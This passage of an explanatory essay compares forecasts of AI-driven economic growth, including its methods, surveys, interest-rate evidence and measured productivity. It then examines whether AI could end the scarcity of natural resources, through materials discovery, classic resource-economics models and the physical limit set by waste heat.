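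Some forecasts give a ten-year total and others a yearly rate, which leads to mistaken comparisons. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports a "25-fold difference" between Acemoglu's estimate of 0.71% and Korinek's of 18% a year. But Acemoglu's figure covers ten years, so the yearly rates differ more than 200-fold.

The table below converts the main forecasts to yearly figures. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects most of the older ones, including estimates by Goldman Sachs, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists and AI specialists. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative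 AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios built for Anthropic and a survey of American adults.

Two of the figures were given without a supporting model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei projected growth of 5–10% together with unemployment of 10–20%, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic CEO Warns of 10–20% Unemployment Alongside GDP Growth at Davos* (2026).

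Where a forecaster gave only AI's contribution, the table adds it to growth of 2% a year.

| Forecast | Place and period | Method | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | United States, ten years after wide adoption | Share of each job that AI could do | 3.5% |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | United States, ten years | Tasks affected × cost saved | 2.1% |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Advanced economies, ten years | Same formula, and comparison with electricity and computers | 2.7–3.3% |
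| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Advanced economies, full automation within 20 years | Growth model | 18% |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | No fixed date | Judgement | 30% or more |
| GATE, 2025 | World, by 2035 | Investment model | 30% |
| IMF, 2025 | Europe, five years | Acemoglu's formula | 2.2% |
| OECD, 2025 | United States and Britain, ten years | Tasks affected, plus links between industries | 2.4–3.3% |
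| Penn Wharton, 2025 | United States, to 2035 | Tasks affected × cost saved | 2.2% |
| Amodei, 2026 | No fixed date | Judgement | 5–10% |
| Economists, 2026 | United States, 2025–29 and 2045–49 | Survey median | 2.5% and 2.5% |
| AI specialists, 2026 | United States, 2025–29 and 2045–49 | Survey median | 2.5% and 3.0% |
| Anthropic, 2026: modest | United States, year to January 2030 | Scenario | 2.4% |
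| Anthropic, 2026: substantial | Same | Scenario | 5.4% |
| Anthropic, 2026: extreme | Same | Scenario | 15.4% |
| American adults, 2026 | Same | Survey answers put through Anthropic's model | 5.3% |

Some of these estimates are for total factor productivity (TFP), so they slightly understate the effect on output. Aghion and Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to get the gain in output per worker, because higher productivity also attracts investment.

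Anthropic's scenarios aren't predictions, and Korinek and colleagues don't assign them probabilities. The 15.4% is a logarithmic growth rate, equivalent to ordinary growth of 16.6%, and it applies only to the last year of a steep acceleration. From mid-2026 to the start of 2030, growth in the extreme scenario averages about 10% a year. Growth in the substantial scenario ends slightly above the 4–5% that Moll and Imas use as a baseline.

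Even the lower forecasts imply large gains in output. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) calculates that the OECD's top figure of 1.3 extra percentage points of growth a year would make the American economy $416 billion larger after one year and more than $4 trillion larger after ten.

Acemoglu made his estimate before AI agents could do much useful work. In July 2026 he said that recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption (Lichtenberg 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*). His concern is about what happens to workers, and it doesn't amount to a higher growth forecast.

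### Why the forecasts differ

Most of the lower forecasts multiply four numbers:

gain in TFP = labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those done with AI × gain on each

Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. He also assumed that it would cut labour costs in those tasks by 27%. Since labour earns a little under 60% of income, these assumptions imply that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.7% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel applied the same formula to their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68% a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's annual rate.

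The formula also roughly reproduces Anthropic's scenarios.

| | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those done with AI | Productivity gain on each | Total gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 20% | 23% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Modest, by 2030 | 20% | 20% | 35% | 0.7% |
| Substantial, by 2030 | 30% | 40% | 57% | 3.1% |
| Extreme, by 2030 | 50% | 60% | 123% | 13.4% |

Acemoglu's estimate and the modest scenario give almost the same total gain, but the modest scenario reaches it much sooner, so its yearly effect is larger. In the extreme scenario, AI can do two and a half times as many tasks as in the modest one, firms use it for three times as large a share of those tasks, and the gain on each is nearly three times as large (measured in logarithms). Multiplied together, these differences make the effect about 20 times as large. Moderate disagreements about each input can therefore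 produce very different forecasts.

GDP rises by more than total factor productivity because higher returns attract investment. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% above where it would have been without AI, and the capital stock is 56% larger. GDP would be 21% higher if investors responded much less, and 43% higher if they could supply unlimited capital at today's rate of return.

The productivity gain on each task is probably the least certain input. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by TIME, estimated gains from conversations with Claude and concluded that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. Its estimates imply that people work about five times as fast with AI. Korinek and colleagues start from much lower gains of 35–57%, based on field trials and on firms at the frontier, even though they work at Anthropic, which would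 benefit from the higher number.

None of Anthropic's scenarios includes rapid progress in robotics, and automated research adds less than 1% to productivity by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say the research effect is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The forecasts of 18% and 30% come from models in which machines eventually do nearly everything, including physical work. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of a slow case, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

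### What economists and AI specialists expect

The most thorough survey, by Karger and colleagues, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with an excellent record and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to answer. The researchers asked them what growth they expected overall, and what they would expect if AI progress by 2030 turned out to be slow, moderate or rapid.

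In the rapid case, AI does most cognitive and physical work better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as they do it today. Robots can do nearly any job in a home or factory. The economists gave this a 14% chance. Their median forecast for that case was growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the AI specialists' was 5.3%. The economists' range was 1% to 7%, and even 7% is far below explosive growth.

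The economists attributed this mainly to slow adoption. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Some pointed out that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth.

These are good reasons to expect little by 2030, but they are less convincing for the late 2040s, when firms would have had nearly two decades to adopt machines as cheap as workers. The models of full automation show that, with such machines, investment alone could raise growth well above 3.5%. The economists' forecast makes sense only if important tasks still need people, or if governments and firms delay adopting the machines for very long.

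Karger and colleagues also tested a view they attribute to Cunningham, that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. They found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mostly because of different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, so better AI alone may not settle the disagreement. This is consistent with the pattern among published estimates, which differ partly because researchers chose to study different kinds of AI. The survey closed before the mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026, and the economists might now consider rapid progress more likely. Even if they became certain of it, their median forecast for the late 2040s would rise by only about one point.

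Ordinary Americans seem to expect much more growth, depending on how they are asked. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. From their answers, the model calculated median growth of 5.3%. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth, the median answer for 2025–29 was 2.4%. Part of the gap arises because the 5.3% is for a single year at the end of the period. The rest may arise because people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or because the model overestimates the growth those beliefs imply.

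### The evidence from interest rates

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour could be more informative than a survey. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that if investors expected AI to cause very fast growth, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should already be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings.

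The standard equation is

r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. ρ (rho) measures impatience, including the yearly chance of not being alive to spend the money. γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Fear of extinction also raises the rate by increasing ρ.

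These figures assume that investors are sure about growth. If they think there is only a 10% chance that money will hardly matter in ten years, because everyone will be either enormously rich or dead, a bond that pays out then is worth about 10% less to them. That raises its yield by only about one percentage point a year, so a small chance of a huge change is hard to detect in interest rates.

In a forum post in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low real rates that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. Real rates have since risen. The real yield on ten-year American government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The nominal ten-year yield had risen by 0.90 points in a year, and Vizer (*10-Year Treasury Yield History*, 2026) attributes the whole increase to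 the real yield. Chinn (*Is It Real?*, 2026) had found much the same in September.

The theory predicts this direction, but the level of the real rate is unremarkable. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, a real rate of 2.9% implies expected growth of 1.9%. The pattern across maturities doesn't suggest a coming boom either. Two-year bonds paid 4.86% before inflation and ten-year bonds 5.07%, which implies an average of about 5.1% for years three to ten. Investors who expected explosive growth in the early 2030s should demand a much higher rate for those later years.

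The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models of the rise in Treasury yields and found that expected short-term rates explained much of it, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). AI could raise those expected rates, but so could central bank policy or heavy government borrowing.

Even low interest rates might not show that investors doubt AI. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* (the EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that prices reflect all available information) points out that an investor who expects AGI soon may just spend more. Rates would move only if tens of millions of people did so. Professional investors could still bet on rising rates and profit as soon as others came to share their view. Another objection is that money might keep its value in a richer world. In the discussion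 of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one commenter suggested that people would value money more if AI gave them longer lives to spend it in, but another replied that low rates were still some evidence against AGI arriving soon.

Inequality could cause safe interest rates to fall, rather than rise, as AI speeds up growth. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI lifts growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. Households that rely on wages expect to be worse off, so they save more and accept lower returns on safe bonds.

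Some evidence suggests that good news about AI lowers rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined American bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. In their model, if γ is 2, the average fall corresponds to a reduction of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly consumption growth.

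Better AI probably wouldn't make investors expect lower growth, so one of the other explanations may be right. Andrews and Farboodi mention two besides Maresca's: wealthy owners of AI companies may save more of their gains, or AI may make US government debt look safer. Thirty events are a small sample, but if the pattern is real, optimism about AI probably didn't cause the rise in rates during 2026. Either way, interest rates are weak evidence both for and against fast growth.

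### Productivity so far

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, uses official data to argue that AI will not match the computer revolution's effect on productivity growth in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). American output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when firms were adopting computers and the internet. In the fourth quarter of 2025 it grew at an annual rate of 1.8%. Frey puts growth over the year at only 0.2%, using figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that remove the effect of people and machines working harder.

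The 1.8% and 0.2% figures are hard to compare directly because one is for a single quarter and the other for a whole year. But longer averages don't show a boom either. Karger and colleagues put average American growth in the five years to 2025 at 2.4% for GDP and about 1% for TFP. Deloitte (2026) forecast GDP growth of 2.2% for 2026. A European Central Bank article that Cunningham quotes puts TFP growth in the euro area lower, at 0.5% a year over the decade before the article's forecast.

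Frey expects AI to do less for productivity than computers did because people have to check its work. Unlike a spreadsheet doing arithmetic, AI can produce convincing mistakes. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for fabricated citations in a court filing, which the opposing lawyers had noticed before the firm did. Frey calls the time spent checking a "verification tax" and cites Catalini and colleagues' theory in support.

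Checking AI output takes more time in some kinds of work than in others. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14%, in jobs where errors are easy to spot. In a METR trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19% slower with AI. That trial used tools from early 2025, which are now far out of date, so it is weak evidence about current agents. The legal example remains more relevant, because a lawyer is responsible for a filing however good the software is.

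Official statistics would show little effect so far even if AI were about to transform the economy. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could significantly affect 14% of tasks and that people used it for about 10% of those, or 1.4% of all work. Given their range of gains on each task, this implies a total rise in TFP of 0.25% to 0.4%. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, that is about 0.1 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations. Almost all of the difference between their scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that we should learn in the next year or two how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising.

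More detailed data may show an effect earlier. Lichtenberg reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is falling by more than 4% a year, according to a dashboard that Brynjolfsson built with the payroll company ADP. However, a Danish study that Karger and colleagues cite found a similar decline among young workers that wasn't strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. Something else, such as weaker demand, may have caused at least part of the decline.

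### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes two ways this can happen: companies spend on data centres, servers and construction, and people whose AI shares have risen spend some of their gains.

The IEA expects the largest technology companies to invest at least $700 billion in 2026, about $300 billion more than in 2025. That increase is 0.9% of American GDP of about $32 trillion. It adds less than that to American growth, because some of the spending is abroad and GDP excludes imported chips and servers.

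This kind of growth lasts only as long as investment keeps rising. If the companies spent $700 billion again in 2027, that spending would add nothing to growth, and any further growth would have to come from what people did with the data centres. TFP is a better test than GDP of whether AI is making the economy more productive, because building data centres raises GDP mostly by using more labour and capital, which doesn't count as a productivity gain.

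### Could GDP miss a boom?

Light is the best-known example of progress that official statistics missed. Conventional price indices followed the prices of what people bought to light their homes, such as candles, lamp oil and later electricity, but each new kind of lamp produced far more light for the same money. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the economist William Nordhaus instead calculated the price per unit of light, using a light meter to test an ancient type of oil lamp. He found that since 1800 conventional indices had overstated the change in the price of light by a factor of roughly 1,000, or about 3.6% a year.

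AI may be a more extreme case. In a paper described by the newsletter Import AI, economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada put the American "AI economy" at about $250 billion in 2025 and estimate that, adjusted for quality, it was growing by roughly 2,600% a year. Yet little of this appears in GDP. One general reason is that when a firm buys AI to produce something else, statisticians count only the final product.

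Adjusting fully for quality would create its own problem, because the result depends heavily on which prices are used. AI on this definition is about 0.8% of the American economy. At start-of-year prices, 27 times as much AI would add 21% to GDP, which is close to explosive growth. At end-of-year prices, it would add only about 1.6% if total spending on AI had doubled. The second figure is nearer to what people gained, because few would have bought 27 times as much at the old price. The quantity of AI can therefore grow very fast without making people much richer.

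Statisticians could miss a large acceleration in growth only if they were wrong about most of the economy. Suppose they reported growth of 2.5% and inflation of 2.1% while true growth was 30%. Prices would have to be falling by about 20% a year, across everything people buy, while the statistics showed them rising. The missing output in the first year would be worth about $8.8 trillion, or $32,000 for each American adult, and people would notice that even without statistics.

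A smaller acceleration might not show up in GDP. One extra percentage point of growth is worth about $1,200 per adult in the first year, and free medical advice, tutoring and entertainment from AI could plausibly be worth that much. Korinek and colleagues also leave out AI use at home, most of which is outside GDP.

Statistics on physical quantities are a useful check because they don't depend on price indices. If factories and robots were doubling output every two or three years, electricity use would almost certainly be rising much faster than the 3.6% worldwide growth forecast for 2026. A boom in software and advice would use far less energy and could go unmeasured for longer.

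## Could AI end the scarcity of natural resources?

People call a natural resource scarce when it is running out, is expensive, or limits economic growth, but one of these can be true without the others. The world's main deposit of natural cryolite, a mineral used to smelt aluminium, ran out in the 1980s, and smelters kept working with a synthetic version. Land in Victorian Britain was expensive but limited growth much less once coal had replaced firewood. Sunlight is free and will last for billions of years, but the amount that reaches Earth each year could eventually limit how much people produce.

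Hassabis claims that resources could stop being the limiting factor in growth. For new energy sources and materials to bring this about, AI has to find them, companies have to produce them at scale, and costs have to fall far enough to matter. Growing demand must also not absorb the whole gain, and no other physical limit can hold growth back instead.

### What AI has discovered so far

Computer programs predict new crystals by calculating the energy of possible arrangements of atoms. They list an arrangement as stable if no mixture of competing compounds would have lower energy. With AI, these calculations need much less computing power, and AI can also propose the arrangements. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted about 380,000 stable crystals. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found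 little evidence that these candidates were new, credible and useful all at once.

The same year, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The chemist Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined its X-ray data and concluded that none of them was new. The main problem was that the predictions give every atom a fixed place, but in real crystals two elements often share the same places at random. This disorder makes a different material. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) examined 35 of A-Lab's reported successes and found that chemists already knew a disordered version of 22. In a correction published in 2026, A-Lab's researchers counted 36 successes from 57 targets, marked four other results as inconclusive and explained that "new" meant new to their prediction system.

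In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues published a stricter test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They tried to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so, melting the ingredients together with an electric arc and examining the results with X-rays. Six compounds formed in the predicted structure, but chemists already knew two of them and a third was a variant of a known compound. Ten formed with their elements mixed at random, and eleven separated into several other substances. The rest formed some other structure or gave unclear results.

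Three new compounds out of 34 is a 9% success rate. The databases each list around 100,000 predictions, so even that rate could mean thousands of new compounds. However, the 34 were not a random sample, and some of the failures might form by a slower method. Success also depends heavily on the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier team that kept to one well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of the 16 it attempted, while another team working on sulfides and selenides made none of 15.

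AI models that generate new structures have had similar problems. MatterGen, a Microsoft model, generated a compound that chemists had already made in disordered form in 1971. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a new type of crystal structure, discovered by experiment, and tests whether MatterGen and another leading model could reproduce it. Neither did within the allotted number of attempts, although the structure consists of two familiar units stacked together.

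Adding more AI agents won't help if they all rely on the same faulty data. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes a search in which a physically inconsistent database entry came out as the best material. At least ten AI agents recorded warning signs, such as an unusually low density, but treated them as reasons for the material's excellent performance, and no agent rejected it. One agent correctly calculated that the copper atoms carried a charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that were not in the file.

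AI can already find new materials, but much less reliably than one would expect from the headline numbers. The bigger problem is that a compound may be new and stable but still not useful for a battery or a solar panel.

### From a discovery to cheap energy

None of these experiments led to a material in commercial use, a step that usually takes years. John Goodenough's team at Oxford identified a key material for lithium-ion batteries in 1980, and Sony began selling the batteries in 1991.

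New materials may also matter less than Hassabis suggests. The price of solar panels fell by around 90% during the 2010s, yet most panels are still made of silicon, which Bell Labs used in the first practical solar cell in 1954. Most of the savings came from bigger factories and better manufacturing. So even if AI never found a better material, robots that build factories cheaply could lower the cost of energy.

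Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, also still needs scientific progress. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center showed that AI could control the magnets that hold the hot fuel in place in an experimental reactor. Later that year an American laboratory obtained 3.15 megajoules from a fusion reaction after its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the fuel. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) cites this milestone as a sign that engineering is catching up with science fiction. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

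Electricity can be expensive even when fuel is almost free, because power plants cost money to build. Suppose a fusion plant costs £5 billion per gigawatt and runs 90% of the time for 30 years, and its owners borrow the money at 7%. Repaying the loan adds about £51 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. If robots halved the cost of construction, that would fall to about £26. If construction costs stayed the same but fast growth pushed the interest rate up to 11%, it would rise to £73. Construction costs and interest rates matter for solar power too, since nearly all of its cost is in building the equipment.

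Hassabis has also made a more modest prediction, reported in eWeek's *Google's Hassabis*, that the benefits of AI models will "far outweigh the energy costs" of running them. Data centres use so little of the world's electricity that small improvements to grids, motors and buildings could be enough to offset their use. Saving a few per cent of the world's electricity would be useful, but it would not remove a limit on growth.

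### Do resources become more expensive as they run out?

In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling concluded that the profit on each unit of an exhaustible resource should rise at the rate of interest. Suppose the owner of an oil field can sell a barrel for £60 and spends £20 to extract it, for a profit of £40. If money in the bank earns 4% a year, leaving the barrel in the ground makes sense only if next year's profit will be at least £41.60. If owners expected less, they would all sell now, and today's price would fall until waiting was worthwhile again.

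News of a future substitute should therefore lower a resource's price today. Suppose owners learn that in ten years a new energy source will replace a barrel of oil for £30. The profit on a barrel will then be at most £10, which is worth £6.76 now at 4% interest. As long as owners expect to have oil left by then, today's price can't stay much above £27. They would hurry to sell, and people may burn more oil in the meantime. But a resource can stop being scarce before it runs out, so some oil might stay in the ground for good.

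Resource prices have not risen as steadily as Hotelling's rule implies. *Capitalism at Work* criticises the rule as a "very special case" because it assumes a fixed stock and perfect information. When prices rise, companies look for new deposits and better ways to extract what they have already found, so known reserves can grow even while people use them.

The economist Julian Simon at first feared overpopulation, but by the early 1970s he was convinced that more people meant more solutions. In 1980 he challenged Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who had predicted mass starvation, to bet on any raw materials he expected to become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay them the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, and they would pay him if it was lower. The world's population grew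 by more than 800 million during the decade, but the metals' total price fell by about 58% after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon was right about how people respond to high prices, but he was also lucky with the dates. Metals were expensive in 1980 after a decade of rising commodity prices, and the price of tin fell sharply in 1985 when an international cartel collapsed. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later found that Ehrlich would have won the bet in most ten-year periods since 1900. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, after years of rapid growth in China, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

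Longer price series are also inconclusive. In David Jacks's data, which go back to 1850, the real prices of commodities extracted from the ground have generally risen, while those of commodities that are grown have fallen. But wages have risen much more. If a metal doubles in price while wages rise tenfold, an hour's work buys five times as much of it. Resources can therefore become more expensive relative to other goods and still limit people less.

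### Can machines replace resources?

Robert Solow, whose growth model appeared earlier, asked in 1974 whether an economy could keep its consumption constant for ever while using up a finite resource. He used the equation

Y = K^a × R^b × L^(1−a−b)

Y, K and L are again output, capital and labour, and R is the amount of the resource people use each year. The exponents a and b measure how heavily production depends on capital and on the resource. Solow assumed that technology and the number of workers stay the same and that machines never wear out. People can then maintain output by building more machines and using less of the resource. He proved that a finite stock of the resource can support constant consumption for ever if a is greater than b.

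To see why, suppose that a and b are equal, so that doubling the capital stock halves the amount of the resource needed. If people add the same number of machines every year, and the first doubling of capital takes 60 years, the next takes 120. During those 120 years they use the resource half as fast but for twice as long, so they use the same amount as in the first 60. Every later doubling uses that amount again, so any finite stock eventually runs out.

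With a at 0.30 and b at 0.05, doubling capital cuts the resource needed by a factor of 2^6, or 64. Each doubling period then uses one thirty-second as much of the resource as the one before. Total future use comes to 12 years' worth at today's rate.

It is hard to believe that after 180 years people would be producing today's output with about one four-thousandth of today's resources and no improvement in technology. Solow's equation allows this because it sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and resources at exactly 1, so there is no limit to how much people can make from a gram of copper. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen objected that production has to obey the laws of thermodynamics, which limit substitution.

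Hamilton (1995) notes that consumption must eventually decline in this kind of model if the elasticity is below 1. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the resource has a weight of 5% in the earlier equation for weak links, keeping output constant requires at least one twentieth of today's resource use, however many machines people build. A finite stock can't supply that for ever.

Solow was aware of the condition, writing that the world "can, in effect, get along without natural resources" if it is very easy to substitute other things for them. *Can the World Get Along Without Natural Resources?* (Fix, 2020) quotes this passage critically. Joseph Stiglitz, also writing in 1974, considered a wider range of possibilities and named three forces that offset resource limits: technical change, the use of capital in place of resources, and returns to scale. AI could affect all three, but technical change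 matters most because it can raise output per unit of a resource even where machines are a poor substitute for it.

Solow's problem also becomes less serious if people stop depending on resources they use up. Solar panels that convert 20% of sunlight into electricity could supply roughly ten times today's energy use if they covered 1% of Earth's surface, an area a little over half the size of the United States. Metals still exist after people have used them. With enough cheap energy, companies could recycle more of them and mine poorer ores, which Binder estimated would slow growth only slightly. Phosphorus is a harder case because crops need it and nothing can replace it, although farmers could waste less and cities could recover it from sewage.

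### Would people use up the savings?

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons warned that more efficient engines would not reduce Britain's coal use, and he called the opposite view "wholly a confusion of ideas". Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for each tonne of iron by more than two thirds, yet their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863 because many more people bought iron as it became cheaper.

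Whether efficiency raises total use depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. If efficiency doubles, the fuel cost of a mile of travel or an hour of heating falls by half. If fuel is the only cost and each 1% fall in price makes people consume 0.5% more travel or heating, total fuel use falls by about 29%. If they consume 1.5% more, fuel use rises by about 41%. Demand for industrial power can respond strongly because cheaper power can create new industries, but rich households don't heat their homes twice as much when heating gets cheaper.

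Economic growth can cancel the savings from efficiency even where people respond weakly to prices. If demand grows by 2.3% a year, it cancels a 29% saving in about 15 years, but at 30% a year it does so in 16 months. People still benefit from the efficiency gain, because they end up with more heating, transport and iron than before. But efficiency alone is unlikely to make an explosively growing economy use less energy.

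### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, even if it comes from a clean source. People use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grows at a constant yearly rate g, the time until it equals absorbed sunlight is

years = ln(120,000 ÷ 20) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Energy use growing at 2.3% a year would take about 380 years to equal the sunlight Earth absorbs. At 30% growth, it would take 33 years. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, uses the 2.3% rate because it multiplies energy use by ten each century and is close to the recent trend. An earlier version of the argument, Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), noted that American energy use had grown by 2.9% a year since 1650.

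Earth would become too hot long before then. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive a formula for the warming:

warming = T × [(1 + h)^(1/4) − 1]

T is Earth's average temperature, 288 degrees above absolute zero, and h is human heat as a share of absorbed sunlight. The formula contains a fourth root because a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a small rise in temperature sheds a lot of extra heat. The table applies the formula to an economy that starts out using 20 terawatts.

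| Human heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7°C | 180 | 43 | 16 |
| 8.6% | 6°C | 275 | 66 | 24 |
| 72% | 42°C | 368 | 88 | 32 |
| 100% | 54°C | 383 | 91 | 33 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6°C could cause global biodiversity to collapse. At about 42°C, Earth could start to lose its water to space. These temperatures don't include the greenhouse effect of burning fossil fuels or other climate changes the heat might trigger. In one comparison, climate simulations produced 0.44–0.54°C of warming where the formula gave 0.36°C.

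The dates are based on the assumptions that energy use grows at a constant rate and that all the heat is new to Earth's surface. The second assumption holds for coal, uranium and fusion, but solar panels mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's best case, solar power adds only 30% as much heat as the same amount of fusion power, but the panels in that case turn all the light they absorb into electricity. A panel that turns 20% of the sunlight into electricity and covers ground that used to reflect 30% of it would add 1.5 units of heat for every unit of electricity. Panels on dark roofs, which reflect little light, would add much less.

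Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that energy use growing by 15% a year would raise Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They take the 15% from the growth of AI's electricity use but apply it to all human energy use from the start. By their figures, AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If its use grew by 15% a year from that level, AI would take more than a century to produce that much heat. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if industry moved into space, as the paper recommends.

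The heat limit is too far away to rule out a burst of explosive growth. In the middle reading of Hassabis's slogan, output would rise 18.6-fold in a decade. If energy use rose as much, the heat released would be about 0.3% of absorbed sunlight and would warm Earth by about 0.2°C. But growth like that couldn't continue for long on Earth. Erdil and Besiroglu answered worries about energy by saying that its use could grow about a thousandfold. If that energy came from fusion, it would warm the planet by about 11°C.

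Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion, to last about 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. If energy use grew by 30% a year, the deuterium would last about 86 years, but the heat from using that much energy would become unbearable decades before it ran out.

### Can output grow without more heat?

Output can grow faster than energy use. According to Murphy, the energy needed for each dollar of world output has fallen by about 1% a year, so output has grown by about 3% a year while energy use has grown by 2%. If output grew by 30% a year, heat from human energy use would reach 1% of sunlight only about seven months later with this 1% annual improvement than without it. To keep energy use constant at that growth rate, the energy needed per dollar would have to fall by 23% every year.

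Murphy doubts that output can keep growing for long after energy use stops growing. Some uses have little efficiency left to gain. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps reach a third of the theoretical limit for white light. Further growth would have to come from activities that use almost no resources, such as counselling or trading art. If half the economy depended on physical resources when energy use stopped growing, and output then grew tenfold each century, food, energy and materials would make up only 0.5% of the economy after 200 years. Murphy thinks that is impossible, because anyone could afford to buy up these essentials and then raise their price.

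The economist Noah Smith replies on his blog Noahpinion that air is essential, finite and free, yet nobody tries to corner the market in it. He also points out that economic growth doesn't mean growth in energy use, and that economists' models don't depend on what happens in 400 years.

Smith is right that an essential good can be almost free, but air is free because there is more of it than anyone wants. Murphy describes an economy that has reached its limit on energy while people still want more. If nothing else can easily replace energy, its share of spending would then rise, as care's did in the Baumol example. Murphy's essentials could still become cheap if people's need for them stopped growing. A person can eat only so much, and a better film or medicine doesn't necessarily take more energy to produce. Smith's point about 400 years is reasonable at today's growth rates but much weaker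 at 30% a year, because the same limit would then be a few decades away.

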